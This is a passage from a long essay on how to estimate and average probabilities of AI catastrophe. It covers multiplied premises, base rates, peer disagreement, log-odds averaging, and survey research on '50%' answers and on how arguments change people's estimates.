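Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account, but such probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose two pictures of the world are equally likely. In the first, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in the second, each has a 10% chance. Each premise on its own then has a probability of 50%, but the probability that all six are true is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%. That is 17 times the 1.6% that results from treating the premises as independent. If the first premise turns out to be true, the first picture becomes much more likely, and the probability of the second premise rises from 50% to 82%. Someone working through the list has to imagine at each step that all the earlier premises turned out to be true and raise the next estimate accordingly,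 and few people raise it enough.

How much this matters for AI depends on whether the premises have a common cause. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggests a few possible ones, such as very sudden progress or a civilisation that handles most things badly, but he sees little connection between how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. He also points out that some predictions consist of many separate steps whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

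Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method more generally. He had used it to estimate whether freezing his body after death could lead to his revival, and critics cited the result as a bad example. He grants that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising steps succeed. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each stage, and he finds that this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is imperfect because businesses have data on thousands of customers at each stage, and there is no such data on civilisations that built advanced AI. His other reason, that building such a model makes people think through the steps, applies better to AI. He also warns that people who give middling answers to everything can contradict themselves. Someone might give 50% to war, 50% to war with Russia and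 50% to war with China, which is consistent only if their country would never fight one without the other.

A low product isn't always a sign of the fallacy. The sceptical reviewer in the table reached 0.4% without going below 15% on any premise, so Soares's complaint has some force there. Another reviewer reached 0.00002%, mainly by giving 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to the premise about humanity losing power. A reviewer who gives a premise 0.1% isn't trying to look moderate, so anyone who thinks that total is too low has to argue about those two premises.

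Multiplication can also go wrong when someone adjusts the estimate that the steps produced. In 2025, a writer who had debated someone at roughly even odds worked through eleven claims and arrived at 31%. The writer then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because accomplished forecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because developers and officials seemed calm, which brought it to 2.76%. A commenter noticed that those three factors would have kept the answer at or below 9% whatever the eleven claims had shown. The writer had treated the factors as likelihood ratios, which should multiply odds, not probabilities. Applied to odds, they lower 31% to 3.8%, but would lower 99% only to 90%. The correction barely changes this writer's answer, but it allows strong support for the claims to produce a high estimate.

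### Who has to prove what

A person who gives up on indifference can start from a base rate, but then has to choose one. Alexander imagines a sceptic who gets a rate of 0% by counting a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity. An opponent gets 100% by counting about a dozen occasions on which an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and claiming that the newcomer always wiped out its predecessor.

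Both tallies have problems. An invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it, so any living sceptic would count zero. The opponent doesn't allow for the possibility that one species gradually turned into the next. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to guide human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

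A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such records into probabilities. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A hundred harmless inventions then give 1/102, or about 1%, and twelve lost predecessors give 13/14, or about 93%. The rule assumes that every long-run frequency was equally likely to begin with, so it also relies on the principle of indifference. A person who trusts the two records equally would average these probabilities and get about 47%, close to even odds.

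These figures give "burden of proof" a definite meaning. Someone who starts at 1/102 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 101 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 13/14 needs a ratio of 1/13. People who demand that the other side prove its case are often just asserting a starting probability, which they also need to defend.

People worried about AI argue that it differs from past inventions in ways that make their record a poor guide. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it. This is a good reason to give the record of inventions less weight, though it doesn't establish how much less. Carlsmith is also drawn to a different base rate, which is that detailed visions of the future "of this type" generally turn out to be wrong, often in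 ways their authors never discussed.

The wording of a claim can also change who seems overconfident. A reader of Carlsmith's draft pointed out that 5% amounts to being 95% sure that there will be no such disaster by 2070, and thought that was an awful lot of confidence. The same estimate may seem alarmist to someone who hears it as a 5% chance of disaster.

A burden of proof can also be a rule about what to do. Courts presume innocence because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent. Someone who wants proof of danger before companies slow down may be proposing a similar rule, and then the debate should be about how bad each mistake would be. People go wrong when they treat the rule as an estimate. Alexander recalls doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who found no studies on whether the virus spread between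 people and announced that there was no evidence it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't.

### Firm and fragile even odds

Two people can both say 50% and differ in how much they know. Suppose one person has flipped a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads, while another has never flipped their coin, which may be heavily biased in either direction. Laplace's rule gives each coin a 50% chance of landing heads next. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 50.5% for the tested coin and 92% for the untested one, so the first person's credence is much more resilient.

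An answer of 50% on AI danger is usually fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. A resilient 50% would need a special reason, such as a belief that everything depends on a choice governments will make in the 2030s, that the choice could go either way, and that nothing observable today bears on it.

An extreme case is a person who gives equal weight to two pictures of the world, one in which the chance of catastrophe is 1% and one in which it is 99%. A discovery three times as probable in the more dangerous picture would raise their estimate from 50% to 74.5%. It would be misleading to describe this person as believing in a moderate risk.

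Carlsmith distrusts talk of probabilities about one's own probabilities and suggests a more concrete version. A person can say there is a 50% chance that six months of further thought would take their estimate above 90%, rather than that they are "50% sure that the risk is above 90%". By that standard his own 5% estimate was unstable, as he acknowledged. Low and high inputs for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

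### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers conclude that a person with so little evidence shouldn't have a single credence. They propose imprecise credences, which are ranges such as "between 10% and 90%". The person holds a set of probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to each one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 turns a range of 10–90% into one of 25–96%. A range distinguishes someone who knows almost nothing from someone who has weighed a lot of evidence and found it evenly balanced, and it doesn't require a person to pick one way of dividing up the future.

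One objection to giving a range instead of a single probability is that it requires two arbitrary numbers instead of one. It is unclear, for example, why the range should be 10–90% and not 8–93%. Defenders can reply that the ends roughly mark the limits of what the evidence allows, and that rough limits mislead people less than a precise number.

A more serious problem is that an honest range may be too wide to learn from. Someone who begins with every probability from 0% to 100% still has that range after any finite amount of ordinary evidence, because some starting probabilities are so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence barely changes them. The usual remedy is to leave out the extremes, which allows learning but requires the person to claim some knowledge at the start.

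A range of probabilities is even harder to use in decisions. Suppose a person's range for a claim is 10–80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and costs them $10 if it is true. Another pays $15 if the claim is true and costs them $10 if it is false. The first bet looks bad at 80% and the second looks bad at 10%, so a cautious person might refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would judge the bets as a package, which works if the person knows both are coming.

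The person also needs a rule for acting when the two ends of the range would justify different choices. Acting on the midpoint means using a single probability again, while acting on the worst end treats 10–90% as 90% and may justify enormous sacrifices on slight evidence. Imprecise credences are a good way to report ignorance, but a person who has to choose will usually end up relying on something close to a probability. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often express a bet about the future even if they never make a forecast.

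### What the number changes in practice

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without some precaution, r the share of that risk the precaution removes, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the precaution, in the same units as L. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, plus the cost C. The precaution is worthwhile if the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

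p × r × L > C

The threshold for p is therefore C/(rL). For a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, the results are as follows.

| Cost, as a share of the loss | Threshold for p | At 5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | act | act |
| 2% | 20% | don't act | act |
| 6% | 60% | don't act | don't act |

A person at 5% and a person at 50% disagree about this precaution only if it costs between 0.5% and 5% of the loss. They should agree on many cheap measures, such as better testing of AI systems, so moving from 5% to 50% may not change whether a person supports testing. They are more likely to disagree about measures such as a worldwide halt lasting decades, which would also delay cures and other benefits.

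People can also disagree about r. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks a measure would remove half of it values the measure as much as someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks it would remove a twentieth. If slowing down lets a less careful rival take the lead, r may be negative, and then a higher p makes the measure look worse.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes its case without a probability. It argues that AI will bring very rapid change and that rapid change is hard to steer, and it recommends what it calls deep agnosticism about where the danger lies. Capable governments, peace and a better understanding of the technology would help against many dangers at once. If such measures are cheap, the formula justifies them at any p from 5% upwards. An expensive measure aimed at a single danger still requires a judgement about how likely that danger is.

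Resilience matters most when there is a chance to learn before acting. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution costing 30 units would halve the risk. At 50%, the precaution prevents 25 units of damage on average, so it isn't worth buying. Now suppose a test could show whether the 1% picture or the 99% picture is true. If the answer is 99%, the precaution prevents 49.5 units of damage on average, for a net gain of 19.5. The test has a 50% chance of giving that answer, so it is worth almost 10 units to a person torn between the pictures, but nothing to a person whose 50% is completely resilient. The person who is torn therefore has a strong reason to fund research, provided the precaution will still be available when the results come in.

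Some people instead treat ignorance as a reason to relax. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that no one foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that AI catastrophe is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander replies with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People could list a hundred things its crew might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, but this wouldn't make the danger 1%. The list has the same defect as the lists used to apply the principle of indifference.

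Cowen has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. He notes that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together, so people who keep thinking about AI will tend to talk themselves into pessimism. That is a fair reason to lower an estimate that came from vivid stories, but it doesn't show that the estimate should be too low to justify any precaution. Others say that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, but a government that sets them aside still has to decide whether to act.

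The opposite error is to act on any possibility of catastrophe, however remote. If L is large enough, p × r × L exceeds C even when p is one in a trillion, so people could justify any precaution by imagining a large enough loss. But a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. If q is the probability that it does, the comparison becomes (p × r − q) × L > C. When p × r is one in a trillion, nobody can tell whether q is larger, so nobody knows whether the precaution helps. At p = 5% and r = 10%, p × r is one in 200, and people can sensibly argue about whether a particular precaution is that likely to cause a catastrophe.

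Ignoring every probability below some cutoff does not solve the problem, because people can divide a risk as easily as they can divide a list of possibilities. A 5% risk spread evenly over fifty years is only about one in 365,000 on any given day. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 and considered each day separately would never take precautions against it.

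## Theory: how much other people's disagreement should move you

Balanced arguments leave people at their priors, and ignorance does not make 50% the right prior. Someone may still arrive at even odds because people who know far more about AI give answers from almost 0% to almost 100%, and siding with either end can seem arrogant. Philosophers mostly study a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On conciliatory views, both should move towards each other's opinion when they find they disagree, while on steadfast views at least one of them may keep their original opinion.

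### The case for equal weight

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, a conciliatory position. Elga imagines two friends judging a horse race. Each regards the other as an epistemic peer, which for Elga means thinking that, if they disagree, they are equally likely to be mistaken. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other equally confident that Horse B won. Elga concludes that each should now think their own answer has only a 50% chance of being right.

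If one friend could instead reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would expect to have been right about seventy times. She would be extremely confident that she was the better judge, without ever learning which horses won. Elga calls this absurd. The argument applies even if she is the better judge, because comparing her verdicts with her friend's gives her no evidence of it.

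Equal weight can mean a figure other than 50%, because it depends on how likely a person would have thought she was to be right before working through the question, given what she now knows about the circumstances. If her friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day turns hot, she can reasonably favour her own verdict. The philosopher David Christensen, who also favours conciliation, gave a harder case in which two people split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Elga allows the first to trust her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that an answer she found insane was probably wrong. She loses that justification if her friend finds her answer just as insane and each of them has been wrong in about half of their past disagreements of this kind.

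People who disagree about AI often find each other's answers absurd. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who put the probability of doom at 70% in 2023, calling people with estimates below about 20% "very unreasonable". Many sceptics have the same reaction to 70%. Unlike the two diners, the two camps have no past cases with known outcomes to show whose sense of what is absurd is more reliable.

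Sometimes the other person simply knows less. Elga describes a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain because she doesn't know that someone has been seeding the clouds. If the cloud-seeder trusts her judgement completely, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. In symbols:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

H is the claim, P stands for the cloud-seeder's own probabilities, and X is what he knows and she doesn't. Likewise, an AI researcher who has seen unpublished test results should use the estimate a sceptical colleague would give after seeing them, rather than the colleague's present one.

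### The case for looking at the evidence itself

Thomas Kelly, the best-known opponent of equal weight, argued in 2005 that how a person should respond to disagreement depends on who judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence strongly supports a claim and only one of two peers recognizes this, that person can keep their view and the other should change theirs. *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (Kelly, 2010) defends a broader Total Evidence View, on which people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a peer disagrees.

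Kelly objects that equal weight can make an unreasonable belief look reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, both end up at 80%. They have followed the rule, but the evidence they misread still supports 10%.

A defender of equal weight can answer that the rule only covers how to respond to a disagreement, and can't correct earlier mistakes. That is fair, but it weakens the rule as a defence of even odds, because a person who reaches 50% by averaging two camps also needs some reason to think the camps' estimates reflect the evidence.

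Kelly's view is hard to apply because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly, so both will think they are entitled to keep their own view. His defenders can reply that a standard may be correct even if people sometimes misapply it, as they do the rules of arithmetic. But people can usually find a mistake in arithmetic by checking the sum, and nobody has a comparable check for a judgement about AI catastrophe.

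The equal weight view may also undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that able philosophers disagree about it, so anyone who believed it would have to become less confident in it. Defenders can reply that a basic rule for revising beliefs has to exempt itself, since otherwise following it could require rejecting it. Critics may find this too convenient, because no other controversial belief is exempt.

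### Who counts as a peer

If people had to suspend judgement whenever intelligent friends disagreed, they would have few opinions left about politics, ethics or philosophy. Elga answers this objection by arguing that people have fewer peers, meaning people as likely as they are to be right about the disputed question, than they think. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have already discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann therefore thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. If Beth has been wrong often enough, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

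Disputes about AI have the same structure. People who disagree about catastrophe often also disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether training gives systems goals nobody chose, how far to trust abstract arguments, and whether governments will react in time. Each side can use the other's answers as evidence of poor judgement. Neutral credentials don't settle whose judgement is better. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at about 20% in 2023, while Hinton's own estimate a year later was above 50% and LeCun dismissed the danger.

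Critics object that Ann has no right to assume her views on the related questions are correct, and that she should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement with Beth. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside so much of what she believes, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she would consider Beth, so the equal weight view does not determine what she should believe. Ann then doesn't have to suspend judgement, but she also has no guidance in the deepest disagreements.

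Philosophers who defend the steadfast view face a similar difficulty. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* notes that they risk explaining a disagreement by claiming private evidence or by saying that the others are systematically misled. Either explanation would mean that the others only seemed to be peers, so these philosophers would still not have explained what to do about real ones.

Elga thinks people should still listen to arguments from outside their own camp, and he expects that most people defer to others much less than they ought to. Two researchers who agree about how capable AI will become and how hard it is to control, but disagree about whether governments will act in time, have enough common ground to judge each other fairly, so both should probably revise their probabilities a good deal. Someone who expects extinction and someone who considers the subject science fiction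 have much less common ground for judging each other.

Unlike people in either camp, the undecided person has not taken sides on the related questions, so they can't dismiss anyone for being wrong about them. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, observes that a non-expert can usually trust an expert consensus, but finds none on this question.

Some reasons for discounting an opinion don't depend on the disputed arguments. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said there is a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030. According to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton responded that Huang has a large financial interest in keeping AI progress going. A listener could have known about that interest before hearing Huang's views on risk, just as Elga's friend could know about the effects of hot weather.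 The same test applies to people whose income or reputation depends on alarm about AI.

### When rational people cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people, even if they never share their evidence. Suppose two people start with the same prior and revise it by Bayes' rule as they learn different things. Their current credences must be equal if those credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

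The probability someone announces can reveal the evidence behind it. In a simple example, two people share a prior of 50%, and each privately runs an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 3 for a positive result and 1/3 for a negative one. One gets a positive result and announces 75%, while the other gets a negative result and announces 25%. Each can work out the other's result from the announced probability, so both multiply the prior odds by 3 and by 1/3 and return to 50%.

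If both tests had come out positive, both people would have announced 75%. Each would then have learned of a second positive result and moved to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Splitting the difference would have left them at 75%. When people have independent evidence, their agreement can justify more confidence than any of them had alone.

Unlike the theorems on merging opinions, Aumann's doesn't require an endless supply of shared evidence. It does require people to share a prior and to know each other's credences in a strict sense, and people who argue about AI don't meet either requirement. One person may start from the harmless record of past inventions and another from what happens to less intelligent species. A published 50% may be a considered judgement or just a way of saying "I don't know", and a speaker may choose a number for its effect. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump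 as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports that Hinton told The Guardian "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk".

Both people must also know that the other reasons correctly. Someone who suspects a sceptic of protecting profits, or a worried researcher of following the crowd, will not treat that person's probability as a summary of evidence. Lasting disagreement about AI therefore means that at least one of Aumann's assumptions is false. Several plausibly could be, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either side is irrational.

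### What splitting the difference gives

People who do decide to average two opinions have to choose a method. The simplest is the mean of the probabilities, (p₁ + p₂)/2. Another is to average the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, and convert the result back. For two people with odds o₁ and o₂, this amounts to:

combined odds = √(o₁ × o₂)

The two methods can give very different answers. In a structured debate between sceptics and worried experts, the sceptics' typical estimate was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, and the worried experts' was 20%, or 1 to 4. Averaging the probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives odds of about 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

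| Two estimates | Mean of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 5% and 80% | 42.5% | 31% |
| 5% and 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% and 99.999% | 52.5% | 98.6% |

With two estimates, both methods give exactly 50% only if the estimates are equally far from 50%, as 5% and 95% are. Whether the camps' estimates meet that condition depends on who represents them. Hanania cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 10%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles were 1% and 25%. The mean could not be above 34% even if everyone in the top quarter had answered 100%. To get 50% from a group like that, a person has to give the most worried members much more weight than their share of the group.

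The mean suits someone who thinks that one of the two camps is right but has no idea which. Averaging log-odds has the advantage of giving the same answer whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both camps accept a likelihood ratio of 10 for some new evidence. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% become 1.2% and 71%, and their mean is 36%. Taking the mean first gives 10%, which the same evidence raises to 53%. Averaging log-odds gives 15% in either order.

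The worried camp considered the new evidence more probable than the sceptics did, so a person torn between the camps should now trust the worried camp more. Giving both camps equal weight again after the evidence arrives ignores that difference, so the gap between 36% and 53% isn't necessarily a flaw in the mean.

Averaging log-odds has its own weakness, because extreme answers can dominate the result. If one person says exactly 0%, as Huang did about 2030, the average is 0% whatever anyone else says. Small errors in reporting extreme views also matter. In a 2024 recording, Hinton described Eliezer Yudkowsky as 99.999% confident of the danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes this, calling such certainty "an insane degree of confidence". Averaging 95% with a sceptic's 5% gives even odds, but averaging 99.999% with the same 5% gives almost 99%.

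People can also average their present opinion with a past one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. Weighting 20% and 80% equally would give 50%, but Elga's view doesn't automatically recommend this. A past self who lacked important evidence is like the forecaster who didn't know about the cloud-seeding. If the past self had the same evidence, their opinion deserves plenty of weight when the person still agrees with them on most related questions, and much less when the person's whole outlook has changed.

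### Opinions that are not independent

Elga accepts that a large number of peers can outweigh one person's judgement. If 99 people get the same answer to a sum and an equally skilled hundredth person gets a different one, she should become extremely confident that they are right, however carefully she worked. This assumes that the 99 worked separately. If one did the sum and the other 98 copied the answer, the 99 answers should count as only one.

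The same is true when people average probabilities. With one sceptic at 5% and one worried person at 95%, the mean and the log-odds average are both 50%. Adding a second sceptic at 5% lowers the mean to 35% and the log-odds average to 27%. If the second sceptic has only repeated the first, the answer should still be 50%. Researchers on each side of the AI debate read the same essays and talk to each other, so most of their opinions probably fall between a copy and an independent judgement.

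Hinton gave his two figures in a question-and-answer session that METR, which tests advanced AI systems, posted in June 2024. His own judgement put the risk above 50%, but he said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. Taking account of "the opinions of everybody I know" brought his estimate down to 10–20%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only the higher figure, which makes him sound more worried than the estimate he considered most plausible overall suggests.

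We can't tell from his numbers how much weight he gives his own judgement. Suppose his own estimate is 50% and the people he has in mind typically say 5%. The mean is 27.5%, so to get 10–20% by averaging probabilities, he would have to give his own estimate a weight between a ninth and a third. But averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 19%, within his range. He probably did no such calculation. In September 2026 he again gave 10–20% and called it a gut feeling.

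Adjusted estimates can mislead people who average them again. Suppose one person's own estimate is 60% and nine other people's are 5%, which gives a mean of 10.5%. If all ten defer to the group and announce 10.5%, a newcomer will see complete agreement and can't tell that one of them disagreed sharply. The newcomer may also count the announcements as ten separate judgements in favour of 10.5%, although nobody reached that number from the evidence. People who expect to defer anyway also have less reason to study the question for themselves. Giving both the personal and the adjusted estimate, as Hinton did, avoids much of this. Others can use his personal estimate when they average opinions, and the adjusted one to see what he believes after listening to everyone else.

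## Experiments: the answer "fifty-fifty" and the effect of hearing arguments

People who answer 50 percent often aren't expressing a probability, and psychologists have identified some of the reasons. Anyone who averages these answers is treating them as probabilities. Other researchers have tested how hearing arguments about AI affects the numbers people give.

### What people mean by 50

In several surveys in the 1990s, people estimated the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and suspiciously many answered exactly 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) traced the excess to how researchers had asked. It appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and vanished when they chose from a scale showing the possible answers. People who really thought the chance was 50% would have had no reason to answer differently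 on a different scale. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin propose that some people have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, which in everyday speech can mean "I have no idea", and write down the matching number.

A few such answers can badly distort the mean. If 80 out of 100 people say 5%, and the other 20 say 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 14%, though the median is still 5%.

In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied what increases the excess of 50s in a large sample of adolescents and adults. People wrote 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about the risk to one person. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers wrote it more often, as did people judging events over which they felt little control.

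Questions about AI catastrophe probably invite the answer "fifty-fifty". Most people have no control over what AI companies do. Researchers also can't ask what percentage of humanities will die out, because there is only one, though they could ask about a hundred imaginary worlds like ours.

Researchers who have already collected answers without a scale can still correct them. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) present two procedures for this in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*. Each estimates how many people would have said 50 on a numerical scale and spreads the surplus over other answers. Suppose 30 people out of 100 wrote 50, and a scale would have produced only 10. The analyst leaves 10 answers at 50 and redistributes the other 20, perhaps in proportion to everyone else's answers. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested the procedures on their own earlier data and then applied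 them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution, so they evidently thought experts could have the same problem. The correction improves the overall distribution of answers, but it can't identify which 20 of the 30 people had no idea.

Deleting every answer of 50% would be a mistake, because some people mean it. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) identified many of those who don't by looking for answers that contradict something else the same person said. He used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 about what $1,000 invested in shares would be worth a year later. People first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, then the chance that the investment would be worth more than particular amounts. Suppose someone says the lowest possible value is $600 but gives a 50% chance that the investment will be worth more than $500. The second answer should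 have been close to 100%, so the person can't have used the same beliefs for both.

By this test, at least 65% of the 50s contained no information. The rest may have been meaningful, or the test may have missed them. The 50s made up at most 70% of all the empty answers Gouret identified. Most of the others were round numbers too, so a p(doom) of 10% or 20% can be just as empty as one of 50%. A similar check would work for AI. Someone who gives a 30% chance that AI will ever be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it will cause one, can't mean both numbers.

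It is simpler to ask people what they meant. According to Gouret, the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, did this in 2008 by asking anyone who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were unsure about the chances. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) put a similar question to 1,020 people who had estimated their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, whatever number they had given. A survey about machine consciousness, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), instead told people beforehand that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely". That may discourage people from answering 50 when they have no idea, but it doesn't by itself give them a better way to answer.

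Replacing numbers with words makes matters worse. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that American intelligence analysts agreed in 1951 to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found less of the fifty-fifty problem when probabilities were given as numbers, with or without a verbal phrase, than when they were given as phrases alone.

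### How the options and the role of chance affect the answer

The answer format also matters for people who don't say 50. AI Impacts, the research group behind the large survey of AI researchers, asked about 570 Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, others moved a slider, and others clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, those given buttons chose substantially lower probabilities. Nathan Young, one of the two people who ran the polls, suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A list can suggest an answer to someone who doesn't have one. If that person treats all the options as equally plausible, as the principle of indifference recommends, their answer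 depends largely on which options are listed.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people gave probabilities closer to 0% or 100% for events they considered knowable in principle, and closer to 50% for events they considered random. For example, if one chess player is a quarter stronger than another, and the same is true of two poker players, most people would be surer that the stronger chess player will win, because luck plays a larger part in poker. This finding seems to conflict with the fifty-fifty studies, which might suggest that people answer near 50% when their uncertainty comes from their own lack of knowledge.

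In one demonstration, 75 basketball fans estimated the chances in three upcoming games. Some read only that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on March 21, and gave the Bulls a 72% chance on average. Others read that the teams would meet on three dates, including March 21, and gave the Bulls 63% for that same game. The extra dates presumably reminded them that results vary from game to game. Across the three games, the answers of fans who saw a single date were on average 14 to 21 points from 50%, compared with 9 to 15 points for the others.

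The two lines of research are compatible because they concern different kinds of people. A fan has an opinion about which team is better, and how much the fan attributes to chance determines how far the fan's probability is from 50%, whereas someone who writes 50 to mean "no idea" has no such opinion. This may also be why mentioning many cases at once reduced the number of 50s in questions about risk but moved the basketball fans towards 50%.

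Two people can therefore find the case for AI danger stronger than the case against by the same amount and still give very different numbers. One might say 85% because they think the outcome depends on facts about neural networks that a clever enough researcher could work out today. The other might say 60% because they think it depends on accidents, elections and who happens to be running which company. The lower number doesn't necessarily mean that the second person has thought less. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that treating events as knowable can improve discrimination but worsen calibration, because people who are already overconfident become more so.

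### What a short argument does

AI Impacts ran its polls to find out whether arguments change people's minds. Participants gave a probability, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a probability again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. To calculate this, the researchers treated an answer range such as 5–25% as roughly the geometric mean of its ends, which is 11%. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap that large between rises and falls would still appear about one time in fifteen, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

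In the first of the four polls, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about one time in eighty. Many of those who lowered their probability still said they found the argument fairly compelling. Each argument in that poll came with a few counterarguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the material, including the argument that competition can produce results nobody wants and that AI will intensify it, and the reply that AI might affect the world's many competitive situations in either direction. When AI Impacts removed the replies in later polls, probabilities went up overall. But these were separate small polls, so something else may have differed as well.

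Participants gave lower probabilities after reading the arguments and replies than they had at the start, though an argument and an equally strong reply should cancel out. The replies may have been better than the arguments, or the first answers may have been so high that any further thought would have lowered them. Before reading anything, participants gave an average of 24% and a median of 11%, and one commenter on the results doubted that the typical American really believes there is an 11% chance of extinction. The commenter proposed adding a response to every counterargument to test whether people react to a reply's content or merely to its existence.

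Much of the movement was probably noise. People who used the slider moved more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts also included a decoy, which was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third for being compelling and third from last for raising probabilities. Some participants may have found it a good argument about music. Still, the decoy's results looked much like those of the real arguments, and with about 45 people per argument, we can't learn much from the ranking about which ones work.

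The appeal to expert opinion, the argument that people who worry about AI make most often in public, did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, so anyone who had started at 24% and trusted experts had a reason to lower their estimate.

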